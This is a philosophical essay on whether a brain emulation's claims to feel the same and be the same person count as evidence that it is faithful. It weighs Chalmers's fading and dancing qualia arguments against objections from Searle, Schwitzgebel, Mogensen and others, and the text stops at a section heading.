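# Self-reports of an emulated person as evidence of faithful emulation

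## What an emulated person could be asked, and why it would claim to be the original

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal mechanisms of a particular brain, not only its owner's outward behavior. Nobody has built one of a human. If someone does, the model will presumably be able to talk, and the people around it will want to know whether it feels as it did before and whether it is still the person they knew. It would probably answer yes to both. The strength of those answers as evidence depends on what produces them, and therefore on how engineers would make the model. Below, the *original* is the living person whose brain they scan, and the *emulated subject* is the person, or apparent person, that running the model produces.

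### From brain to model

The basic plan, from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), is to scan a particular brain's structure in detail and write software that behaves in essentially the same way as that brain. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work into stages. Researchers first record activity in the living brain. After the brain's owner dies, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modelers turn the map into equations and use the recordings to set the values the map doesn't provide. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that it receives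 light and sound and its activity produces movement or speech.

Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough to emulate it. A team might therefore have a working emulation and still be unable to tell from the code what the emulated subject feels. This is one reason people would resort to asking the subject.

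A program can also talk like a person without being an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its states also change by the rule f, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states.

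Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Outward behavior can mislead even when a simulation includes a real wiring diagram. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's simulated nervous system to a fly's simulated body and trained the link between them until the body walked.

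So far, emulation proper has got no further than rough models of insects. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the wiring of one fruit fly, 172,433 neurons, in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources in its arenas, compared with 18% when they shuffled the connections. However, two hand-written rules linked the network to the body, and one of them computed the turn toward or away from a smell. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists learning, hormonal changes and internal state among the features largely missing from another fly model, and these are close to what a person would report on. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter,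 and 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully proofread. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility.

### What would make an emulation faithful

Whether something is an emulation is a separate question from how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a quantity, the degree to which a model's predictions match a biological reference. For an emulated person, the reference has to be an individual. Minnick and colleagues scored their model against the general behavior of fruit flies, and had no behavioral record of the one female whose wiring they used. A similar score for a human emulation would show that it was a plausible human being, but not that it matched a particular person. Linssen and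 Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, including individual traits, skills and memories, which they would compare with a battery of tests. The aim is to match the original's results rather than to score highly, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

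An emulation cannot match the original exactly, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, and two runs of the same brain would diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Similarly, a *faithful emulation* here is one whose abilities, memories, character and feelings match the original's within normal day-to-day variation. An *altered emulation* differs from the original in some mental respect, whether or not anyone notices.

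Alterations could occur at every stage. Linssen and Koene point out that reconstruction software can miss synapses, and since memories probably depend on synapses, the omissions might erase or distort some memories, much as amnesia does. A simulation whose time steps are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony, and neither fault would be obvious.

### Three questions about the emulated subject

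People who ask whether an emulation "works" are usually asking more than one question. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the emulation will be conscious and whether it will be the same person as the original. He also distinguishes an intermediate question, whether a conscious emulation would have conscious states like those of the original.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Some hold that consciousness is essentially biological, and others that it depends on causal organization, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers takes the second view and argues that a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the brain, would be conscious and have the same experiences. This would not settle whether the isomorph is the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches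 him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. Kent (2019) makes the same distinctions in *Replication Ethics* from a more cautious starting point, saying that an emulation might reproduce all of a person's behavior without being conscious, and might be conscious without being that person.

Someone can also remain the same person while their mind changes. Most people would say that a man whose stroke has left him short-tempered is still the same man, though his mental states have changed. So sameness of mind and sameness of person need separate evidence. The concern here is mainly sameness of mind, which ordinary evidence can help to assess. The original had abilities, habits and moods that left traces, and someone can compare these with what the emulated subject does and reports. Consciousness cannot be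 ignored altogether, since anyone who thinks that no computer can feel will regard every emulation as altered in the respect that matters most.

### Four kinds of report

What the emulated subject might say about itself falls into four kinds. Take Chalmers's example, a man called Dave.

Claims about memories or traits, such as "I broke my wrist when I was nine" or "I lose my temper in traffic," are the easiest to check. Relatives, medical records and tests from before the scan can confirm or contradict them, and so can Dave himself if the scan leaves his brain intact. If the scan destroys his brain, nobody can confirm a memory that he never shared with anyone.

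Outsiders can partly check reports of present states, such as "my back hurts" or "I am enjoying this," by seeing whether the behavior fits. They could also inspect the activity of the whole emulated brain, which no doctor can do with a patient, although Linssen and Koene concede that researchers cannot yet interpret such activity in general. Chalmers remarks that there is also no "consciousness meter" to settle whether the emulated person feels anything at all.

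A *sameness report* is a statement such as "I feel just as I did before the scan." It bears most directly on whether the emulation is faithful, but it is harder to check than it looks. It compares the present state with a past state that no longer exists, and the emulated person can reach that past state only through a memory that went through the same scan. Old test results can stand in for the memory when the report is about something measurable, such as typing speed or vocabulary, but there are none for how coffee tasted or how grief felt.

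An emulated person might also make an identity claim, such as "I am Dave." No available measurement bears on such claims, because people who agree about every detail of the procedure still disagree about them. Philosophers have long argued over an imaginary teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40.1% of philosophers called this death and 35.2% called it survival. Kent allows that new discoveries could change the debate, as they did for fatherhood. Before genetics, people might reasonably have thought that, in doubtful cases, being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people care about. Something similar could happen with personal identity, but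 it hasn't yet.

### Where the claim comes from

If, an hour before the scan, someone asks Dave who he is, he will say that he is Dave. The causes of that answer in his brain include his memories, his name, and a lifelong habit of thinking of himself as one continuing person. The scan captures the structures that hold these, and the model runs them, so the emulated subject gives the same reply when asked the same question. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the reply depends on the rules f and g, the input, and the state x, and both the rules and the starting state come from Dave. Nothing in this process tests whether Dave has survived. The emulated subject will remember lying down in the clinic and will now find itself awake, and its sense of having survived may consist of nothing more than that.

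The claim is therefore predictable before anyone switches the model on. It would not even show that the model is an emulation, since a language model trained on Dave's diary could also produce the sentence "I am Dave."

Chalmers illustrates the difficulty with a scan that spares the brain, leaving two conscious beings, whom he calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original and DigiDave as a copy at best, but DigiDave starts with the same memories and the same conviction of being Dave. Kent notes that copying an existing emulation would probably cost far less than scanning another brain, so there might be a great many DigiDaves. Even if a thousand of them claimed to be Dave, their agreement would not strengthen the evidence, because every claim would derive from the same scan.

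An emulated person's claims about survival will also depend on what the original believed about it. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners of biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. They asked respondents to assume that emulation was done as well as possible and to consider it as a way of reviving them personally (or someone they knew, if they had no interest in biostasis). Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would be revival and that experience would continue, and three leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected the opposite, one leaned toward it, and one was unsure. The sample is small and comes from a field that attracts optimists, so the proportions mean little. But people who know the subject well still disagreed, even when they all assumed that the emulation was a technical success.

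One respondent saw what this implies for testimony, writing that "identity is as identity does." This person explained that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition remain enthusiastic, while someone with philosophical reservations would be expected to feel uneasy on learning what they were now running on, unless they had accepted the idea beforehand.

Suppose the same clinic scans one of the thirteen and one of the four with perfect accuracy. One emulated subject says he has survived. The other says he is a copy and the man who came to the clinic is dead. Unless survival depends on what a person believes about it, the two cases are alike, so one of the statements is false. The statements show which belief each scan copied, but not whether anyone survived.

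An emulation's opinion about whether it survived may still be slight evidence of its fidelity. If the emulation of a lifelong enthusiast doubted that it had survived, the engineers would have only a weak reason to look for a fault, because a faithful emulation can change its mind. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body behind could by itself shift someone's personality, needs and goals, so they argue for running the first tests directly after the procedure. A skeptic might also wake up, think "well, here I am," and immediately drop the skepticism, and a mere copy would find that thought just as convincing.

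There are three main views on how much such predictable testimony is worth as evidence. The first is that an emulated subject deserves the same trust as any rational person. This view draws on Chalmers's doubt that people could be functioning normally and "swearing that nothing has changed" while their experience had faded. The second is that the report proves nothing, because the subject would give it whether or not its experience had changed. The third treats the report as an instrument with an error rate, which experimenters could measure by finding out how often people notice changes in themselves and how often they report changes that never happened.

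## The view that the report deserves the trust given to any rational person

The case for taking an emulated subject at its word comes from an argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) that what a system is made of makes no difference to what it experiences, so long as its parts are organized in the right way. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. The argument bears on testimony because it depends on whether someone who talks and reasons normally could be badly wrong about what they are feeling.

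### What a functional isomorph is

Chalmers describes a system's functional organization by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules connecting them. Under these rules, each component's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all the components, and the system's outputs depend on those current states. Chalmers does not specify what kind of thing each component is. A brain and a computer have the same organization if someone can divide each into the same number of components, with matching states and rules.

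Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. The second condition is needed because Chalmers's sleeping twin might have the same wiring but would not be having his experiences. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Treating the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be far too coarse, but the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

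This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of emulation. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes the ideal case, a "perfect upload" in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of every neuron and of any other brain part that matters. He assumes this is possible. If neurons do something no computer can calculate, no program can be a functional isomorph of a brain. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is therefore conditional. It says that if a nonbiological isomorph of a conscious brain can exist, it has the same experiences as the brain.

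Chalmers accepts that an isomorph without any experience involves no contradiction. He claims that the laws of nature don't allow one, but he presents this as the most plausible view, not a proven one. He supports it with two thought experiments, each of which starts by assuming his opponents are right.

### Joe, who says he sees bright red

Suppose that silicon chips cannot support experience. There could then be a machine, which Chalmers calls Robot, that is a functional isomorph of Dave but feels nothing. Now imagine converting Dave into Robot by replacing his neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. Tiny transducers convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes the response, and other devices convert it back. The rest of the brain receives the signals the neuron would have sent, so Dave behaves as he would have anyway. Once chips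 have replaced two adjacent neurons, they can communicate directly, without the devices between them. The process continues until chips have replaced every neuron.

Dave is watching a basketball game. The uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is loud, and he has a throbbing headache. By assumption, the series of cases begins with these vivid experiences and ends with none, so the experiences either vanish all at once or fade.

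If experience vanished all at once, swapping one neuron for one chip would wipe out a whole field of experience, and swapping them back would restore it. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any threshold, such as 50% or 25% of the brain, would be arbitrary, and since the replacement could proceed in steps smaller than a neuron, the presence of experience might depend on a few molecules. Physical systems that magnify small causes into large effects pass through intermediate values, and intermediate values of experience would amount to fading.

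Joe is Chalmers's name for someone partway along. Where Dave saw bright red, Joe sees faint pink, and shades that Dave could tell apart look the same to him. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache only as a twinge. But Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, so he says what Dave would have said. He exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. If beliefs depend only on how a system functions, he also believes what he is saying. Joe is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, even though he is sincere, attentive and reasonable.

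According to Chalmers, we have no good reason to think that such a person could exist. In every familiar case, conscious beings who are not distracted or irrational can form accurate judgments about their experience. When experience fades in ordinary life, functioning changes with it. Someone falling asleep does not believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog, whose experience of color is poorer than ours, is also worse at telling colors apart. But Joe distinguishes wavelengths of light as well as Dave ever did. Nor can Joe secretly know the truth while his voice says something else, as the philosopher John Searle once imagined. His remaining neurons do what they always did, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done, so nothing in him could be the new belief. Chalmers concludes that the experience does not fade, and therefore that Robot was conscious.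 Mogensen rejects this conclusion, arguing that it may be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, but still considers the argument perhaps the strongest for the view that consciousness does not depend on any particular material.

### The switch

Joe's case leaves open whether an isomorph might have vivid experiences of a different kind, such as seeing blue where Dave sees red. The replacement series does not settle this, because somebody whose experience was halfway between red and blue would not be out of touch with it. The contrasts and intensities he reported would really be there. Chalmers therefore constructs a second case.

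Suppose that Dave sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. Between them is a series of intermediate brains in which chips have replaced 10% of the neurons, 20%, 30%, and so on. Ten steps too small to notice could not add up to the change from red to blue. So two neighbors somewhere in the series differ in at most a tenth of their brains but have noticeably different experiences, meaning that a person who had both could tell them apart. For simplicity, assume that one of these neighbors is Dave, who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue.

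Dave now gets a copy of Bill's silicon circuit as a backup for the matching neural circuit in his head. Both circuits receive the same inputs, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of his brain. With the switch set to the neurons, Dave sees red. When it is set to the silicon, he matches Bill in every respect that matters, apart from some neural tissue that no longer affects anything, so he must see blue. Flipping the switch back and forth therefore makes his experience alternate, or "dance", between red and blue.

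Dave does not notice. The two circuits send identical signals to the rest of his brain, so everything there goes on as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. Even if he were concentrating on the apple's color, he would say that it had been the same red throughout.

In 1995 Chalmers considered this even harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is sudden and happens in plain view. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading case as the stronger of the two. Chalmers also lists exceptions. The switch could change a dark red into one so slightly darker that nobody could tell, or alter something at the edge of vision that Dave was not attending to. The circuit also has to be fairly small. If it made up half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers treats these exceptions as minor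 loopholes in a theory of consciousness, but they matter more for assessing testimony, because they mean it deserves trust only about large changes in experiences the subject is attending to.

### The same trust that everyone else gets

Both cases rely on the premise that a conscious being who is rational and paying attention can judge its own experience reasonably well and will notice large changes in it. Chalmers bases this premise on what we observe of conscious beings, so it is an empirical generalization, and evidence could in principle count against it.

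He also points out that the molecules in a living brain are always changing, while its cells keep doing much the same jobs. If a change of material could alter experience without the person noticing, the way colors look to each of us might be changing all the time. We dismiss that idea because we assume that we would notice. Anyone who drops this assumption in order to doubt an emulated subject can no longer use it to defend his own belief that red looks the way it did a minute ago.

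This is the best reason for trusting the emulated subject's word as much as Dave's word before the scan. Its weak point is the comparison between replacing neurons with chips and the body's ordinary replacement of molecules. People who think that experience requires living tissue can answer that ordinary turnover replaces parts of neurons with the same kind of material, whereas the surgery replaces neurons with something else. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw a line except at the level of function, but they would say that living tissue is another, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade them.

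### An experiment whose result is known

Chalmers says it might be possible to install such a switch in his own head and have him describe what happens. He sees no point in doing so, since "we know what the result will be." He would report a constant shade of red. He adds that he would then be more convinced than ever that experience depends on functional organization, and that the evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute," though not a proof.

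These remarks are difficult to reconcile. He will report no change whether the chips preserve his experience or turn red into blue, because the parts of his brain that produce speech receive the same signals either way. Someone who accepts the setup can predict the report with certainty on both hypotheses, so hearing it should not make either more likely. The same goes for any increase in Chalmers's own conviction, which would also occur in both cases.

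On Chalmers's view, then, the report is probably true. The support for this comes from the general reliability of rational people about their own experience and the knowledge that the circuit is an exact functional duplicate. Both are available before anyone questions the subject, so the support does not come from the subject's making the report. It is reasonable to trust such a report if the premise holds, but it is a mistake to treat it as a successful test of whether experience survived the switch.

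Chalmers stipulates that the circuit is a perfect duplicate, but real engineers would have to check, so they would still have a reason to run the experiment. If the subject said that the apple had turned blue, they would know that the circuit was sending different signals from the neurons it replaced. An answer of "no change" would therefore be some evidence that they had built the circuit properly, at least in the respects that influence what he says. It would be evidence about his experience only for someone who already accepted that functional duplicates have the same experiences.

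### Patients who deny that they are blind

Some people are certainly mistaken about large parts of their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see. If they can be so wrong, perhaps Joe can be too.

Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational. Once the processes that form a person's beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes," and the person might as easily believe that he is Napoleon. Patients who deny their blindness confabulate, giving false accounts of themselves without realizing it. Joe has no such symptoms. His conversation is sensible, and his beliefs follow from one another as well as Dave's do. So the premise allows that a conscious being can be massively mistaken about its experience, but not if it is rational and its cognitive mechanisms are intact.

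According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects to this reply because he thinks it natural to say that Joe does have a pathology, since whatever Joe uses to judge his own experience gives completely wrong results. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions exactly as Dave does, but that assumes that health depends only on functional organization, and whether experience does too is the point in dispute. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, but he would not be surprised if somebody found one, because something about Joe is so obviously strange.

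The reply also depends on whether the patients reason poorly in general, which is a question for clinical evidence. If they do, a careful interviewer could tell them apart from someone like Joe. But if they reason well about everything except their sight, ordinary conversation might not reveal the problem, and sounding sensible would be a much weaker reason to trust them. Chalmers can stipulate that Joe's reasoning is sound, but somebody would have to establish this for a real emulated subject, and the subject's own assurance that it was thinking clearly would not be enough.

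### Whether people would believe it

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers predicts that if partial brain replacement becomes common, it will convince most people that emulated people are conscious. Once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and are behaving normally, few will seriously think that they have stopped being conscious. As replacement is gradually extended to the whole brain, people will accept complete emulations as conscious too. Calling such people zombies, beings who behave normally but feel nothing, will seem like calling people of another ethnicity or gender zombies. Chalmers also predicts that people who have gone through the process gradually will say that they are still here, and that the belief that it kills them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous."

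He may be right, but the agreement would not be further evidence. The friends and relatives would be responding to behavior and speech, which exact functional duplication would preserve even if experience had faded. Chalmers himself says it would remain logically possible that the process was turning everyone into zombies.

Surveys suggest that people would be hard to convince that an emulated person has feelings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes studies by Caviola and Ladak in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who seemed human in every way. They then learned that she was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed that she had feelings. When participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma and an ant had real feelings, 70% rated the ant higher. In another version, Emma was a whole brain emulation with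 all the brain capacities that make people sentient, but this raised her rating only to about the same level as the ant's. Giving the emulation a biological body made no further difference.

Hearing a machine describe its feelings did not persuade people either. Caviola also reports an experiment with Allen in which participants could earn more money by "harming" the language model GPT-4, which the experimenters had instructed to act as if it were sentient. When harmed, it described its suffering at length and pleaded with participants to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, and they tended to regard the pleading as pretense. That was a sensible reaction to a program instructed to play a part. An emulated person would have no such instructions, but listeners might not appreciate the difference.

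*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants in total, includes one result that favors Chalmers. The paper appears to describe the same line of research as the Emma studies, so it is not separate confirmation. Describing the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain raised the ratings somewhat, but they rose most when it had gradually changed from a human into an AI while keeping its memories and other psychological traits. This is roughly the process Chalmers expects to change people's minds. Average ratings were still low, although individual answers about the more advanced systems varied widely. The participants were also imagining a stranger, whereas Chalmers is thinking of people's own families. Caviola warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel in future situations, and that attitudes could shift quickly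 once people meet such systems.

### Copies that are not exact

Chalmers's argument concerns only exact functional duplicates. When he discusses Searle's suggestion that silicon implants might slowly paralyze the patient, he writes that the principle "does not even come into play" if the implants don't reproduce the brain's organization.

No emulation built from a scan is likely to meet that standard. Even a faithful one would match the original only within normal variation, so the argument covers it only if we also assume that tiny differences in organization make only tiny differences to experience, which seems reasonable. But the practical worry is larger errors, such as the missed synapses and badly chosen time steps that Linssen and Koene describe. Suppose that a faulty scan loses some of the connections that made music moving to Dave. His emulated counterpart listens to a favorite record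 and says that it sounds as good as ever. He is not a functional isomorph of Dave, so the cases of Joe and the switch give no reason either to believe or to disbelieve him.

Someone might still argue from the premise that a rational, attentive listener would notice if music had gone flat. But in the switch case Dave is looking at the apple when the change happens, whereas the emulated subject can only compare the record with a scanned memory of the music. The premise also covers only people whose cognitive mechanisms are intact, and a bad scan could damage the ability to notice that something is missing.

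If the emulation is altered, at least, the answer is no longer certain in advance. Only some faults would make the emulated Dave complain, and Chalmers's argument provides no way of telling which.

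## The view that the report would be the same either way and so proves nothing

John Searle thought that a person's experience might disappear while chips kept the person's behavior going. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, he describes this from the patient's side. As surgeons put more silicon into your brain, your field of experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, say "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually your experience shrinks to nothing, while your behavior stays the same.

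Chalmers replies that nothing in such a brain could carry the patient's new thoughts, which include a desire to cry out, a feeling of amazement and the belief that he can't see. He admits that it might seem barely plausible that chips could turn a few experiences from red to blue. It is much harder to believe that the thought "Nice basketball game" could become "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" while all the processing stayed the same. Only a strong dualist, who thinks that beliefs need no counterpart in the brain, could accept that.

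This is a good reply to Searle, but it does not make the testimony more useful. A blind patient who could not form the belief that he was blind would sincerely think he could see. The voice would say "red" whether the patient saw the object, knew he was blind but could not say so, or was blind without knowing it.

The likelihood ratio, a standard measure of the strength of evidence, is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If a report would be the same either way, the ratio is 1, so hearing it shouldn't change anyone's confidence that chips preserve experience. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand should still be 80% sure afterward.

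Chalmers would deny that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and his critics have attacked this claim in several ways.

### How wrong people already are

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objected early on that healthy people may already be making mistakes of this size. When asked how much they are experiencing right now, some people report a great deal, including a wide visual field full of detail, background noise, and the pressure of their shoes. Others say that they experience only one or a few things at a time, and that they had no feeling in their feet until somebody mentioned them. Schwitzgebel doesn't think that the two groups merely use words differently, or that their experiences differ that much. If he is right, at least one group is badly wrong about its own experience.

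He also suggests how the mistake could arise. Thinking about your feet may create the feeling you were checking for, so that it seems to have been there all along, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Schwitzgebel argues that if ordinary people can be this wrong, it is not absurd that Joe, Chalmers's half-silicon man, should be wrong too.

The objection shows that large errors about experience don't require brain damage. But the disagreement is mostly about experience outside attention, while Chalmers's premise concerns experiences that people are attending to. Both groups could agree that the jersey they are staring at looks bright red. Joe is wrong about the jersey, the noise and the headache all at once, and the dispute over shoes involves no error quite like that.

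In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) sets this objection aside and makes a different one that would work even if ordinary people were excellent judges of their own experience.

### Why trust the half-replaced subject?

The newer argument began as a criticism of a proposed test in which patients check for lost experience while surgeons replace their brains bit by bit. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, say the test has an "audience problem", meaning that the people who feel the need for it have reason to distrust its result. Schwitzgebel criticizes Chalmers on the same grounds.

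The stages of the operation run from r<sub>0</sub>, the patient before surgery, to r<sub>n</sub>, which has only chips. Chalmers wants to persuade somebody who doubts that r<sub>n</sub> feels anything. r<sub>n</sub> will say that it has vivid experiences, and anyone who trusted such statements from r<sub>n</sub> would need no argument, so the doubter must think they are unreliable.

Chalmers then asks the doubter to accept that a subject somewhere in the middle could not be badly wrong about its experience. But it would be odd to distrust r<sub>n</sub> and trust the subject just before it, which differs by a single neuron, and the same goes for each earlier subject. Distrust can extend back from r<sub>n</sub> just as trust can extend forward from r<sub>0</sub>, and the thought experiment gives no reason to stop either at a particular point. Chalmers needs trust to extend to wherever experience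 would fade.

The claim that introspection, the examination of one's own current experience, is never wrong doesn't help. Someone who doubts that r<sub>n</sub> is conscious can accept the claim and say that r<sub>n</sub> is not introspecting but producing its answers some other way, or reject it and say that r<sub>n</sub> may be introspecting badly. In either case, the same could be true of the half-replaced subject. The only people left already believe that r<sub>n</sub> is conscious and don't need convincing.

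Chalmers has some reason to treat Joe differently from the fully silicon Robot. His premise is about conscious beings, and if Robot feels nothing, "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong." Joe still feels something, so the premise covers him. This makes the two ends of the series a little less symmetrical than Schwitzgebel suggests. But Chalmers bases the premise on conscious beings with ordinary biological brains. The doubter wants to know whether it also holds for someone whose brain is half silicon, particularly if there is an obvious way such a person could be wrong.

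### The patient who says he is thirsty

Udell and Schwitzgebel use a toy model to show how the report could stay the same. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that detects what a person is feeling by querying other regions. One of these, region B, normally produces the feeling of thirst. Surgeons replace it with a chip that does everything region B did. When the module next queries it, the chip returns the same signal that region B would have returned. The module therefore registers thirst, and the patient, after careful reflection, says that he is still thirsty.

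If the chip cannot support experience, he is wrong, and he could not have avoided the error by being more careful. The chip returns the right signal because that is part of region B's function, not because anyone designed it to fool him.

Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. A man with perfect eyesight will say the tree is green, and his mistake isn't bizarre, because his eyes are receiving exactly the light a green tree would have sent them. Someone who is reliable in normal conditions can still be fooled by a substitution like that. The switch in Chalmers's other thought experiment is the same kind of substitution, so Schwitzgebel would expect Dave to miss the change from red to blue.

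Real introspection is unlikely to work like this, as Udell and Schwitzgebel admit. Their argument requires only that people's judgments about their own experience depend on signals a chip could duplicate. Some philosophers would deny this, because they think a judgment such as "I am feeling *this*" contains the feeling itself. On their view, a patient who had lost the feeling of thirst could not make the judgment. But he would still say the words, so his doctors still could not tell from them whether he felt thirst.

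### Keeping the premise and rejecting the conclusion

Mogensen resists Chalmers's argument without supposing that any definitely conscious person is badly mistaken. He starts from a biological view of consciousness, on which Dave's vivid experience of the game is a certain pattern of activity across his brain, much as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. The chips preserve the overall pattern, so replacing neurons never turns it into a different pattern of brain activity, one that might be an experience of pale pink. Replacement only makes it doubtful whether the pattern is still *brain* activity. It clearly is when there are only a few chips and clearly isn't when there are no neurons left, but in between there is no definite answer.

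In Mogensen's analogy, admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of a different philosopher.

Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's full, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience. No definitely conscious person is seeing pink and calling it red, so nothing violates Chalmers's premise about conscious people. There is also no stage at which anyone could truly say that this subject has the experience and the next one lacks it. Joe may wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious. But there is no agreed example of indeterminate consciousness, so no past observation suggests that people in that condition would judge it correctly.

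Some philosophers think that vague terms have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. If so, replacing one particular neuron would end a vivid experience, which Chalmers considers highly implausible. Mogensen does not, and he compares it to writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience might become more and more marginal while the scene the experience presents stays just as colorful until the experience ends.

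The difficult case for Mogensen is an operation that replaces all the neurons for vision first. One would expect Joe to still hear and smell the game but see nothing, while insisting that he could see. He would be like Searle's patient, except that he would not be horrified. To avoid this result, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole, so that hearing cannot remain definitely conscious while sight definitely disappears.

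This assumption, called holism, is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. Critics often reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Some of that activity may be unavailable for report, in which case healthy people can have experiences they can't describe. So these critics have their own reason to doubt Chalmers's premise. Mogensen allows that someone might find a way around the dilemma.

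If he is right, people can keep trusting one another's reports of their feelings, but they can't learn anything about experience from an emulated subject's reports. Dave, Joe and Robot all say that the uniforms are bright. The rule that conscious people know what they are feeling applies to Dave, but no one can apply it to Joe or Robot without first deciding whether they are conscious.

### Would the apple seem to change?

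The switch thought experiment, in which Dave's experience alternates between red and blue, is closer to what an emulated subject would face, because it involves comparing one moment with an earlier one. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima criticize it in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998). They agree that it would be very strange for someone to experience an apple changing from red to blue and not report it, but they deny that anyone in the thought experiment has that experience.

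Their subject, Bob, has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. They call him CarboBob when his own cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one, so flipping the switch changes Bob's experience. But Chalmers needs Bob to experience the change itself, which SiliBob can do only if he can compare his blue with CarboBob's red.

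Van Heuveln and colleagues think SiliBob can't use his memory to notice the change, because remembering a color involves reactivating some of the machinery for seeing it. He would have to do this with the silicon cortex, so the apple he remembers is also blue, and as far as he can tell its color has never changed.

They also imagine that each flip of the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob's experience depends on his present physical state, which would be the same if CarboBob had never existed, so it is hard to see how SiliBob could be aware of a change from CarboBob's experience.

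This second version is much like waking up after a destructive scan. When the emulated subject says "I feel just as I did before," the same new machinery produces both the present feeling and the remembered one. If that machinery changed how everything feels, it would presumably change how the memories feel too.

Van Heuveln and colleagues discuss only exact duplicates, but the reasoning seems to extend to some ordinary faults. A scanning error that made colors duller might make remembered colors duller to the same degree, so that comparing the two would not reveal the change. But people also remember facts about their experience, such as having bought a painting because they loved the blue in it. An emulated person who knew this and felt nothing in front of the painting would have a reason to suspect that something had changed.

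### What functionalists can reply

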